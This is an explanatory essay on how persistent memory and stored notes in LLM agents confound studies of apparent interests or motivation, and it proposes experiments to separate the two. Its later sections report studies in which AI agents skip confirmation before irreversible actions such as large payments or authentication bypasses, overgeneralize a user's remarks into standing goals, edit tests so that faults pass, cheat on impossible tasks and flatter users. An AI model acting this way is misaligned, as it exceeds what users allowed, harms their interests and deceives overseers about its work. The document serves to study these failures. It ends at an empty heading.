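# Persistent Memory in Studies of What Motivates Language Models

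## How a language model acquires a history

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, a program that supplies instructions and tools, calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it requests. Some researchers now ask whether such agents have anything like lasting interests or goals. One way to study this is to give an agent free time and observe what it does. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) asks what a capable agent does when no reward, verifier or curriculum specifies which activities are worth pursuing.

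A lasting interest takes time to show, but a language model on its own has no memory of its past. Researchers usually supply one by storing text and feeding it back in. However, the stored text can itself produce the behavior they hope to observe.

### Nothing carries over between calls

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model as a stateless function. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability p_θ(y | x) to each possible continuation y, where θ stands for the weights. It can use only the text that fits in its limited context window. Answering does not change θ, so the next call uses the same model, with no trace of the last one.

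Conversations seem continuous because software resends them. *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, tells them to send the full conversation with every request. They may include replies in that history that Claude never gave. Anthropic also has a newer option that briefly stores the conversation on its own computers, so that each request carries only the new messages. This changes where the history is stored but leaves the weights as they were. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes the arrangement as a loop that the user never sees. The user sends a message and gets a reply, but the loop takes in the message with the accumulated history and produces both the reply and a longer history for next time.

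### One turn of the memory cycle

An agent that works for days needs text that remains after a conversation ends. The scaffold keeps this text in a memory store outside the model and carries it from one session to the next. Each entry is called a note, and the agent usually writes it.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a typical version. Suppose an agent repairing a piece of software gets half of the failing tests to pass, then writes a note about its progress. The model can't save anything itself, so it outputs a request to create a file containing the note, and the developer's application executes the request and stores the file. When a new session starts, the model outputs a request to list the memory directory and another to view a particular file. Selecting notes and bringing them back is called retrieval. The application inserts the file's text into the context window alongside the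 new instructions, and the agent acts again with a record of the unfinished repair.

A model's habit of checking its earlier work comes partly from the scaffold. When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic's service automatically instructs the model to view the memory directory before doing anything else, to "check for earlier progress", and to record its status, progress and thoughts as it works. A researcher who enables the tool to look for spontaneous persistence is therefore also prompting some persistence, perhaps without realizing it.

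Other scaffolds load notes without the model requesting them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes Claude Code, a programming agent that starts every session with the user's standing instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's own notes. Anthropic treats both as context rather than enforced settings, so the model may not follow them. Notes can still sustain long stretches of activity. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude, while playing Pokémon, reads its own notes after its context resets and continues in-game training sequences that last for hours.

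Context compaction serves a related purpose within one long session. When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold has a model summarize it and starts a new window from the summary. The compaction prompt partly determines what the summary keeps, and the agent continues without the rest.

The agent may not know that compaction has happened. Waites set up an agent so that a single message triggered compaction, then asked whether it had experienced compaction, and it said no. It described the summary in its context window accurately, but said it was a briefing that the system had provided at the start. Once Waites added a line giving the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly. This is one demonstration with one agent, but it is consistent with how models work, since a model can tell how a piece of text reached it only from what the text itself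 reveals.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, conclude that memory is "just another form of context". *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes much the same point about agents that write reflections on their experience and later retrieve them. The reflections accumulate, but the model that reads them each session has the same weights.

### Action given memory

All of this fits in one line:

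a ~ π(· | prompt, memory, observation)

Here a is the agent's next action, such as a message, a web search or an edit to a file, and ~ means "is drawn at random from". The policy, π, is the model with its fixed weights, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action. The dot stands for those actions, and the vertical bar means "given". The prompt is the instructions and the task, if there is one. The observation is whatever the environment presents at that moment, such as a list of search results. Memory is the stored text that retrieval has placed in the context window. In the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write nearly the same thing as a function, and set the memory term to null when retrieval is off.

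Because the action is a random draw, two runs from an identical starting point can part ways. One run of anything is weak evidence.

The memory term also includes only what is retrieved from the store. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that learns without any change to its weights, splits the policy into the probability that retrieval selects a stored item and the probability that the model takes a given action after reading it. Multiplying the two for each item and adding the products gives the overall probability of the action. Suppose a store holds two notes, and the model performs some action 90% of the time after reading the first and 10% of the time after reading the second. If retrieval picks the first note 80% of the time and the second 20%, the action occurs with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If those retrieval odds are reversed, the probability drops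 to 0.26, even though the model and the contents of the store are unchanged.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) came close to isolating the effect of memory on behavior. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 U.S. midterm elections, with the same instructions and the same ten search results for each question. Only a short memory about the user varied. A sentence stating that the user likes to read a particular publisher raised the share of answers citing that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. For one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, the share for right-leaning publishers rose from 8% to 58%. A memory that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable effect on average, so the content of the memory mattered, not just its presence.

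The effect of a memory also depended on the model's weights. In another test, Hagar used a memory that the user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited those articles, with or without the memory.

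In Hagar's experiment the researcher wrote the memories, whereas in *Experience Rot*, by Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), agents gained experience by doing tasks. An agent first completed a task with a simple online service, such as one where priority 4 is the highest, and then did a similar task. Sometimes the service had switched without notice to a version where 1 is the highest. The documentation gave only the range, 1 to 4. Agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for agents whose experience was still valid and 23% for agents whose experience was out of date. In these runs the earlier task was in the same conversation, but the failure also appeared when the researchers moved the experience into memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills.

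An agent's memory can outweigh the information in front of it. In one variant, a service had changed an input and the current tool definition showed the change, but experienced agents still succeeded only 49% of the time. The definition would list a field called "guests", and the agent would fill in "attendees", as it had before.

### What a claim about motivation adds

"The agent worked on this for ten days" describes behavior. "The agent is interested in this" attributes a disposition, which is a tendency to act in certain ways that comes from the weights and appears across varied inputs. It therefore implies something about days that nobody observed, such as days with a different opening instruction or other notes in the store. In terms of the formula, a description reports actions drawn under one setting of prompt, memory and observation, while a claim about disposition means that π favors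 those actions over a wide range of settings. A direct order to do something else would interrupt almost any interest, so a careful claim has to include the range of settings it covers.

The phrase "comes from the weights" excludes some cases that philosophers might include. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses a simulated character whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It attributes the character's complicated behavior to a disposition to act in ways that would tend to make the party a success. That seems a fair description of the whole agent, model and text together, but the goal came from the text. With a different initial description, the same model would presumably have planned something else. Whether the agent has a desire and whether the model has one are separate questions, and researchers studying free activity can unknowingly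 treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second.

Asking the agent doesn't settle much. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) warns that models may not behave according to the dispositions they report, and Waites's agent was confidently wrong about its own recent past.

A better approach is to change the circumstances. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a test for telling a stable disposition from a response that a prompt has steered: sustain the steering for a while, stop it, and then measure behavior in matched situations without the original prompt. The proposal concerns emotion-like states, but it applies easily to motivation. Persistent memory complicates the test because a memory store supplies earlier text again, so for an agent that rereads its notes every morning, the steering never stops.

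A model's weights and the text it is given can both affect the same measurement. *EigenBench* (2025), a test in which models judge one another's answers, paired each of five models with each of five personas, among them utilitarian, taoist and corporate, assigned through a short piece of text. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the resulting scores and the model for the other 21%. The paper takes the model's share as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. That share would probably have been larger with five milder personas.

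### Ten days of moths

A hypothetical agent has ten free days. Every morning the scaffold opens a new session with the same prompt, which tells the agent that the day has no assigned task and that it may use its tools as it likes. On the first day the memory store is empty, and the agent begins a catalogue of moths. It works on the catalogue for the next nine days. Before each session closes, it saves its pages to the store with a note that ends with the words "continue the catalogue".

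The weights may favor moths so strongly that the agent would have picked them every morning without the note. It would then also pick them with an empty store. This can be called a fresh choice, meaning that the agent chooses an activity again with no record of having chosen it before. Alternatively, the agent may have picked moths on the first day almost by accident, from dozens of about equally likely activities, and then followed the note on the nine later mornings. This is carry-over, where an activity continues because stored text transmits it from an earlier session. The logs could look identical in both cases, but only in the first would all ten picks express an interest in moths.

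Carry-over also depends on the weights, since a model that ignored its notes would carry nothing over. But a tendency to continue whatever the notes describe is not an interest in moths, because a model with that tendency would spend ten days on bridges if given a note about bridges.

The note is a confound, a second factor that is present along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result on its own. From the second morning on, the supposed interest never has a chance to act without the note present. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found a similar confound in personality testing. They gave 56 models a questionnaire that includes items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A real trait raises agreement with one kind of item and lowers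 it with the other, while a habit of choosing high numbers raises both. Among some 21,000 people, the two kinds of answer on neuroticism had a correlation of −0.82. Across the models it was +0.68. Over the five traits measured, a bias toward one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. The models could look as if they had steady personalities, but the bias was detectable because the two explanations predicted opposite answers on some items. Ten days of moths under the same note include no comparable test to separate the effect of an interest from the effect of the note.

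The stored text is also an enabler, meaning that a behavior cannot occur without it, whatever disposition lies behind the behavior. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that rediscovers the same code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an essay on how memory may affect an agent's beliefs and values, compares the memoryless model to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the job. Adding memory can improve performance substantially. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory of past verdicts and corrections achieved 2.6 times the single-trial success of a version with a static reference collection.

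Without a store, the moth agent could at best start a new catalogue every morning. It could not return to an earlier one to improve or finish it, which is what people usually mean by a lasting interest. Wiping the store overnight would delete both the instruction to continue and the catalogue itself.

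## What memory allows a study of motivation to test

If an agent spends ten days on moths, the claim that it is interested in moths could be about the weights alone, the weights with a particular prompt, or the whole system, including its notes. Each claim needs a different experiment, so a researcher has to decide which one to test before starting.

| Claim about | Example | Keep fixed | Vary |
|---|---|---|---|
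| The weights | This model favors moths | The model | Prompts, notes, tools |
| The weights and a prompt | Under this free-day prompt, this model favors moths | The model and the prompt | Notes |
| The whole system | This agent keeps returning to its moth catalogue | The model, the prompt and the agent's own store | Interruptions, rival projects, setbacks |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, similarly sorts agents' capabilities into weights, context and harness (another word for the scaffold). A study of motivation also has to separate the prompt from the notes, because the researcher writes the prompt and the agent usually writes the notes.

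A claim can be true of a system but false of the model inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which adding explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. The system had an ability that the bare model lacked, and a system could similarly have an interest that its model lacks. Ten days of moths are some evidence that the system has an interest, but almost no evidence about whether the weights do.

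### The notebook objection

Some philosophers would object to separating the notes from the agent. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he decides to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that both of them believed the museum was on 53rd Street all along, since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They then imagine Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto whose notebook mistakenly gives 51st Street, so he walks there instead. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs even though their bodies are identical.

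The moth agent looks a lot like Otto, who relies on a notebook for his memory. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that what people converse with is best understood as a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory, rather than as an abstract model. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, similarly says, "The model is ephemeral. The agent is not." On this view, a researcher who deletes the agent's notes and reports that it has no interest in moths is like someone who takes away Otto's notebook and reports that he doesn't know where the museum is.

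The objection is right for a claim about the whole system, since the note is part of that system and carry-over is how it works, but it fails for a claim about the model. Perrier and Bennett point out that two agents can share one model while using different stores. If the agents' notes lead one to moths and the other to bridges, the model they share can't explain the difference. Twin Otto supports this reply. If the two men differ only in their notebooks, a description of what they have in common has to leave out the address. Clark and Chalmers themselves accept that the brain is "a proper and distinct object of study", because it holds the basic resources that a person takes everywhere. The weights similarly hold whatever a model brings to every agent built on it.

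Even the claim about the system needs evidence. Clark and Chalmers count the entry in Otto's notebook as a belief because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily access it and automatically endorses what he reads. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously endorsed the information in the past. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies these criteria to agents and observes that automatic endorsement belongs to the loop in which a model consults its memory store and acts, not to the store itself. Automatic endorsement can therefore vary between models.

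Letta tested something close to this by having another model play a user who pressed agents, for up to 20 turns, to disown their memories. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 eventually insisted that its memories "were NOT written by past-me". Letta, which has a product to sell, counts that as a failure, but its testers had planted the memories, so the agent had some grounds for saying so. Still, an agent that disowns its notes under pressure doesn't endorse them automatically, and there is less reason to count those notes as part of it.

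Beliefs also differ from interests. Otto's notebook holds an address, while the wish to see the exhibition arises in Otto. "Continue the catalogue" is closer to the wish. Clark and Chalmers mention extended desire only in passing, in the example of a waiter who remembers a customer's favorite meals. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a stored belief can also change what an agent pursues. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* describes a hypothetical agent that records the conclusion that some animals are people, which greatly changes how it applies its existing commitment to helping people.

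### Fresh choice and carry-over

Trials without memory measure fresh choice directly. The researcher reruns the moth agent's first morning many times, each time with an empty store, and counts what it picks. If the agent picks moths on 150 of 200 mornings, it has a strong preference for them under this prompt. Trials with other prompts could support the same claim about the weights.

A 0.75 chance of picking moths each morning still wouldn't explain the ten days, because without memory the probability of ten in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. The agent would need to pick moths about 93% of the time to have even a one-in-two chance of an unbroken run. So an agent can have a real preference for moths and still be consistent mostly because of its notes.

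Published experiments usually offer a narrower choice that doesn't require a memory store. *Social Priors* (2026) gives a model two tasks and tells it to pick one and complete it, though the model may opt out. Every pair appears in both orders, in case the model favors whichever task comes first. Half of the 60 core tasks are creative and half tedious, and the experiment also varies who benefits, such as a user, a third party or nobody. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used forced choices with 20 models and found that they avoid tedium, choosing shorter tasks when the work was dull, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. They also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled their own free writing. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

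Carry-over can occur without an underlying preference. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. No secret choice existed at that point, because every run had the same transcript and therefore the same model state. The researchers then picked an option by random sampling and placed it in the history. The model's later preference matched that option in about 99% of branches.

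An arbitrary draw had become an almost perfectly consistent preference. The models' explanations also matched the pick, so the moth agent could probably give good reasons for liking moths whether or not it would choose them again. Carry-over may well be weaker in free activity, because a guessing game requires the player to stick to its secret and a free day doesn't.

### Tests that need a memory

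Without memory, a model starts each trial with no record of earlier ones, so a study can't test whether it returns to its work after an interruption, loses interest after repetition, responds to its own progress, or gives something up now for the sake of a later session. Persistent memory makes all four tests possible. It also introduces a rival explanation for the results, which is that the model has no preference among activities and does whatever its notes suggest.

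A note can suggest an action without ordering it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through tasks in three simulated environments. The agents could still see the history and could ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, still acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household and 94.6% in an online shop, but only 36.7% in a set of science tasks. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the history suggested a concrete next step, and in 28.9% when something was left to choose. An obedient model that reads a half-finished catalogue of moths might therefore continue it even after the researcher deletes the words "continue the catalogue".

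To test return after interruption, the researcher can give the agent an unrelated job for two days and then another free morning. By then the store should contain notes on two half-finished projects, the catalogue that the agent chose and one that the researcher assigned. The notes on each project should be similar in length, give equally clear next steps and contain no instruction to continue, and their order should vary between runs. If the agent is motivated by its own project, it should return to that one more often. An agent that only follows its notes has no reason to prefer either project, so it should choose whichever appears first.

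Needing a reminder doesn't count against motivation, because people need reminders too. *Omo* (2026), a paper about resuming work with AI agents, cites evidence that human memory for an unfinished goal fades unless something in the environment cues it. It also cites a study of 10,000 programming sessions in which programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute and usually looked for context first.

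Loss of interest is harder to test, since a motivated agent might either persist or get bored. The researcher has to make a prediction beforehand, and the finding about tedium suggests one. In some runs the agent copies wingspans into a table, and in others it writes descriptions of moths. The notes end with the same invitation to continue in both. If repetition wears out an interest, the agent should become more likely to quit as the record of past sessions grows, and this likelihood should rise faster for the table. An agent that is only obeying the notes would continue either project for as long as they invite it to.

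How a model's chance of quitting changes over time matters more than how many times it quits in total. A model that dislikes tables from the start might have the same chance of quitting every morning, and would soon abandon the table without its interest having declined. *AI Revealed Preferences* measured separate choices, so it leaves open whether aversion to tedium builds up.

Testing whether an agent responds to progress requires a fork, in which several copies of the agent continue from the same saved moment under different conditions. Suppose the catalogue includes a key for identifying moths. One copy's notes record that the key worked on most specimens, while another's record that it failed on most. Both sets of notes end with "continue the catalogue". An agent that cares how the catalogue turns out should repair the key after the failure, while one that only follows its notes would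 add the next species in either case. A conscientious model would presumably also repair a failing key in an assigned project, such as a catalogue of bridges, so the researcher needs to run the same fork there. The results would indicate a special interest in moths only if the agent responded more strongly in the moth project.

It also matters whether the agent takes the progress to be its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities, showed them advice from a fictitious second model and let them answer again. Gemma 3 12B, a small and now old Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, the rates were not significantly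 different, at 31.3% hidden and 33.2% visible.

The moth agent might therefore persist with its work partly because its name is on the pages. Researchers could measure the size of this effect by running another fork with the same pages credited to a different agent.

To test whether an agent will give something up in one session to benefit a later one, a researcher can limit its tool calls. Suppose the agent has 100 calls a day, and building an index for the catalogue takes 30 of them but saves time only from the next day on. The researcher tells some copies that the store will survive the night and others that it won't. A motivated agent should build the index only if told the store will survive, and should use more calls on its own catalogue than on an assigned project. An agent that merely obeys its notes will build the index whenever they recommend one, regardless of what it is told about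 the store, and will use as many calls on either project. Anthropic's automatic instruction to record progress would make the result harder to interpret, so the researcher should use a scaffold without it.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested how costs and rewards change models' behavior and compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment. The two correlated reliably, although more closely in some models than in others. If the reward comes in another session, the agent also has to expect that session to matter. Nearly every model in Letta's tests described itself as something that ends with the current conversation. An agent with that view might skip the index even if it cares about moths. The researcher can ask a separate copy what it expects to happen tomorrow, which keeps the question out of the working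 agent's context.

### Changing what the notes record

A simpler test changes one word. The researcher marks the catalogue "unfinished" in one fork and "finished" in another. A motivated agent and an obedient reader should both continue the unfinished catalogue, so that fork can't distinguish them. A fall in activity in the "finished" fork is also weak evidence of motivation, because Liu and colleagues, using a meaningless task, found a difference of about 70 percentage points between states with and without an obvious next step.

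What the agent does after finishing a catalogue of moths is more informative. An agent interested in moths might check its old pages or start on butterflies. A memory store full of notes on moths could prompt any model to do the same, so the researcher should compare this behavior with what the agent does after finishing an assigned catalogue of bridges. If the agent is motivated by an interest in moths, it should stay closer to moths than to bridges. If it is only following its notes, it should leave both subjects equally often.

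The other test uses a note that conflicts with the agent's usual choice. Once trials without memory have shown that the agent picks moths on three mornings out of four, the researcher adds a note in the agent's style recording that it has been cataloguing bridges and plans to continue. An agent that simply follows its notes will catalogue bridges. If the agent has a strong interest in moths, it should return to them in at least some runs, immediately or after a few sessions. A model that ignores all notes would also return to moths, so the researcher first has to check that the model follows notes about activities it has no preference between.

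Models differ in how often they accept a false record of their own preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models pick the better of two responses, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Models were more likely to accept it when their first preference had been weak, as one would expect if a real preference helps a model somewhat to resist.

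However, each model's first answer and its reasons were still in its context, so it could check a false claim against them. When Wu left only the choice in context, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every one. In the moth test, the store would contain no true record to check, so any resistance would have to come from the weights.

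Wu also pressured models openly while stating their choices correctly, and the median model gave up its preference in 91.4% of trials. A contradicting note should therefore report the bridge project without urging the model toward it, because otherwise the test measures how easily the model gives in.

Kumaran and colleagues found more resistance to a false record in a task that the model could answer correctly. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the false answer 74.5% of the time and its real one 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying the record. But a free day has no correct answer, and a false record may change a preference for moths more easily than an answer about which number is even.

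### What survives erasure

The researcher can also delete the store after the ten days and give the agent one more free morning. If the weights haven't changed and the deletion is complete, the agent is in the same state as on the first morning. If it now picks moths at a high rate over many trials, it would have done so before it wrote any notes. If the preference disappears, it depended on the notes. That counts against the claim that the model itself had the interest, but the system with its notes may still have had it.

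Studies of people with amnesia can make erasing memory seem more revealing than this. Johnson, Kim and Risse's *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985) studied patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder associated with heavy drinking. The patients came to prefer melodies they had heard before as strongly as the comparison groups did, although they were much worse at recognizing them. In a second experiment, the patients saw photographs of two men with made-up biographies, one describing a good man and the other a bad man. About 20 days later they recalled almost nothing of the biographies, yet 78% preferred the good man. Their impressions were less extreme than those of people with intact memories.

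Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, reported that a forgotten choice can also change preferences. Twelve amnesic patients ranked 15 art prints, chose which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home, and later ranked the prints again. The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 places, compared with 1.98 among people without amnesia. But when patients recognized a print from the choice, they correctly remembered whether they had chosen or rejected it only 44% of the time, about chance, compared with 91% for people without amnesia.

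That result now looks doubtful. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, attribute it to a statistical artifact. Rankings are noisy, so someone who ranks two prints about equally and then picks one probably liked it a little more all along. A second ranking will tend to show that existing preference, which can look like a change caused by the choice. To control for this, Chammat and colleagues also had people rate some items twice before choosing between them. In 12 patients with milder memory impairment, forgotten choices produced no more apparent change than this control did. Only remembered choices changed preferences, in both patients and healthy people. The experiments with melodies and biographies didn't depend on the patients' own choices, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

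The patients who preferred the good man had forgotten the story, but it had still changed their brains in some way that affected their preference. Experience doesn't change a model with fixed weights like this, so anything that remains after its memory is completely erased was there at the start. An agent whose developers also fine-tuned its weights on its experience would be more like the patients, and deleting its notes wouldn't return it to its starting state.

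If the weights are fixed, the ten days cannot affect the agent's preferences after complete erasure, so the researcher knows the right answer in advance. If the erased copies pick moths more often than first-morning copies do, by more than chance would explain, some record has probably survived, such as a draft in a working folder. If the two groups behave alike but an analysis of choices and ratings shows a change, the researcher should suspect an artifact like the one in the art-print study.

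## How stored notes can produce apparent goals

Suppose the moth agent's web search is broken on its first morning, and it can reach only a folder of moth photographs. It starts a catalogue because there is little else to do. Before the session ends, it writes a note: "Current project: moth catalogue. Next: hawk moths." The note leaves out the broken search. The next morning the search works again and the agent could do anything, but it reads that it has a project, so it catalogues hawk moths and records that too. By the fifth morning the store holds four entries about moths and nothing about the outage. A researcher who reads the store will find what looks like an aim the agent has held all week.

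*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* pairs the policy with a second equation, which updates the memory. A shortened version is:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)

M_t is the store at step t, x_t is the input, a_t is the agent's action, and o_t is the feedback from the environment. U is the procedure that writes to the store and tidies it. The store records each action and influences the next one, so a chance event on day one can still affect what the agent does on day ten. The model usually decides what to write down, and it can leave out the conditions under which a note applies.

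### Notes from harmless chores

In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues tested what happens when an agent carries memory from a harmless session into an unrelated one. They used five Claude models and, for a smaller set of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In the main experiment, each agent did one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note with its memory tool. Each chore was run with six versions of the reply, for a total of 120 sessions per model. The researchers also used the system prompt to ask the agent to keep a note that would help the user in future sessions, which probably encouraged it to look for something lasting to record.

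The test tasks had much higher stakes than the chores. A model acting as judge rated the stakes at a median of 9 out of 10 for the test scenarios and 2 for the chores. In 200 simulated scenarios, half from everyday life and half from coding, a user asked for an irreversible action, and inspecting the situation revealed a reason to check with the user first. Another 100 scenarios had no user to ask but offered an optional check that would expose the problem.

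The agent faced these scenarios in a fresh session with no memory, with the raw transcript of the earlier chore, or with its own note. The researchers put the memory into the context window automatically, so retrieval played no part. They counted an action as unsafe if the agent skipped the check. These are the rates of unsafe action in the everyday-life scenarios where the agent should have asked the user:

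| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Rates in the coding scenarios were similar, even though all the notes came from coding chores. In one case, a user had told Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results, and the agent saved a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. When later asked to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account, the agent raised the problem in all ten runs without memory and applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note.

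The runs without memory are evidence against the explanations that the model was reckless or that it cared more about speed than about the user's money. Someone who watched only the payment task might conclude either one.

### Losing a condition, or ignoring it

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original history, H, justifies some behavior. Let sc(m) be the situations that the wording of the memory, m, covers. Let sc_π(m) be the situations in which the agent, π, acts on the memory.

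An agent overgeneralizes in writing when it records a memory broader than the events behind it, so that sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). It overgeneralizes in reading when it stretches the memory beyond its wording and acts on it in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m).

The moth agent's history justifies working on moths while the search is down. Suppose the search is down on 10% of mornings and the agent follows its notes to the letter. If its note reads "work on moths when search is down", it works on moths only on those mornings. If the note omits the last four words, the agent also works on moths on the other 90% of mornings, when the original reason doesn't apply. An agent could also have the full note and work on moths every morning anyway, but that would be a failure to read the note correctly.

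A transcript keeps the original conditions, so any unjustified action that follows from one is a failure of reading. Sonnet 4.6's 34% with transcripts is therefore a fairly clean measure of that failure. The further rise to 79% with notes is harder to interpret. Errors in writing the notes may explain only part of it, because notes are also shorter than transcripts and easier to apply. When the task was to carry out a batch of decisions marked as already reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with both notes and transcripts.

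Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 permission notes with the instructions behind them, on a five-level scale running from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The model rated 93.0% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by 2.05 levels on average. But narrow notes were not much safer. In one comparison, notes in the lower levels of the scale led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, against 86% for notes at the top. A researcher who finds no sweeping instructions in a memory store could therefore be wrong to conclude that the notes are harmless.

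### A remark about speed becomes a goal

The experiment most relevant to motivation replaced the permission with a priority. In the opening request for a chore, the user added, "you should prioritize speed here." The word "here" limits the priority to that task. A model acting as judge classified 77–99% of the resulting notes as recording a standing goal, depending on which model wrote them. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to the original task.

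One Sonnet 4.6 note recorded that the user "values speed" and preferred fast execution to extra confirmation. Later the agent received a proposed fix for unreliable logins that would let people in without authentication whenever the identity provider timed out. It enabled the fix in all ten runs with the note and in none without it. Across the scenarios where the agent should have asked the user, priority notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to between 51% and 57%.

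These notes describe a goal that the agent attributed to a user, whereas on a free day the agent would record its own choices. Liang and colleagues did not test whether agents broaden notes about their own choices as readily. They probably would, since "I worked on moths today" can become "I am working on moths" about as easily as a remark about one chore can become a personality trait of the user. But this is an extrapolation, and a study of free activity should check it by comparing each note with the session that produced it.

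Notes can also push the same model in opposite directions. In another experiment, users either described a painful event and asked for kindness, or complained that uncritical feedback had let their errors through. The models then compared pairs of poems, one of them attributed to the user. After the requests for kindness, all five Claude models chose the user's poem more often when it was the weaker one, by 26 to 35 percentage points. After the complaints, all five chose the user's poem less often when it was the stronger one, and Opus 4.7's rate fell from 55% to 24%. Opus 4.7 also found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Two agents built on this model could seem, after one conversation each, to be gentle in one case and harsh in the other.

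### A correct repair in the wrong place

Liang and colleagues also studied notes about procedures. Agents worked on small programs where the code was correct and locked but a test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. Each agent kept one note over ten such sessions. The agent then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the locked code had a fault, such as giving an unknown user administrator rights.

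In 82% of episodes with notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts. Across the five models, 79% of the altered tests kept the same check but replaced the expected value with the faulty output, the same kind of repair that had been correct before. The transcripts also contained those earlier repairs but had almost no effect on Sonnet 5, which apparently needed the repair written out as a procedure.

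The researchers then used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating it. The same kind of note raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%. Among the other three models, the rate rose by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Opus 4.7.

Fable 5's resistance comes partly from how the runs were scored. Liang and colleagues stopped runs at 300 messages and counted the stopped runs as not cheating, and notes changed how often runs reached that limit. Among finished runs, the cheating rate rose with notes from 22% to 34% for Fable 5 and from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8. Finished runs aren't a random sample, so the true effect on Fable 5 is uncertain, but it is probably larger than one percentage point.

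The wording of individual notes may also matter a good deal. Opus 4.8 hid the faults in 41% of episodes after ten repair sessions but only 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from 600 episodes but only six notes, so a couple of unusual notes could account for the drop, and running more episodes with the same notes would not rule that out.

### Readiness to follow notes differs between models

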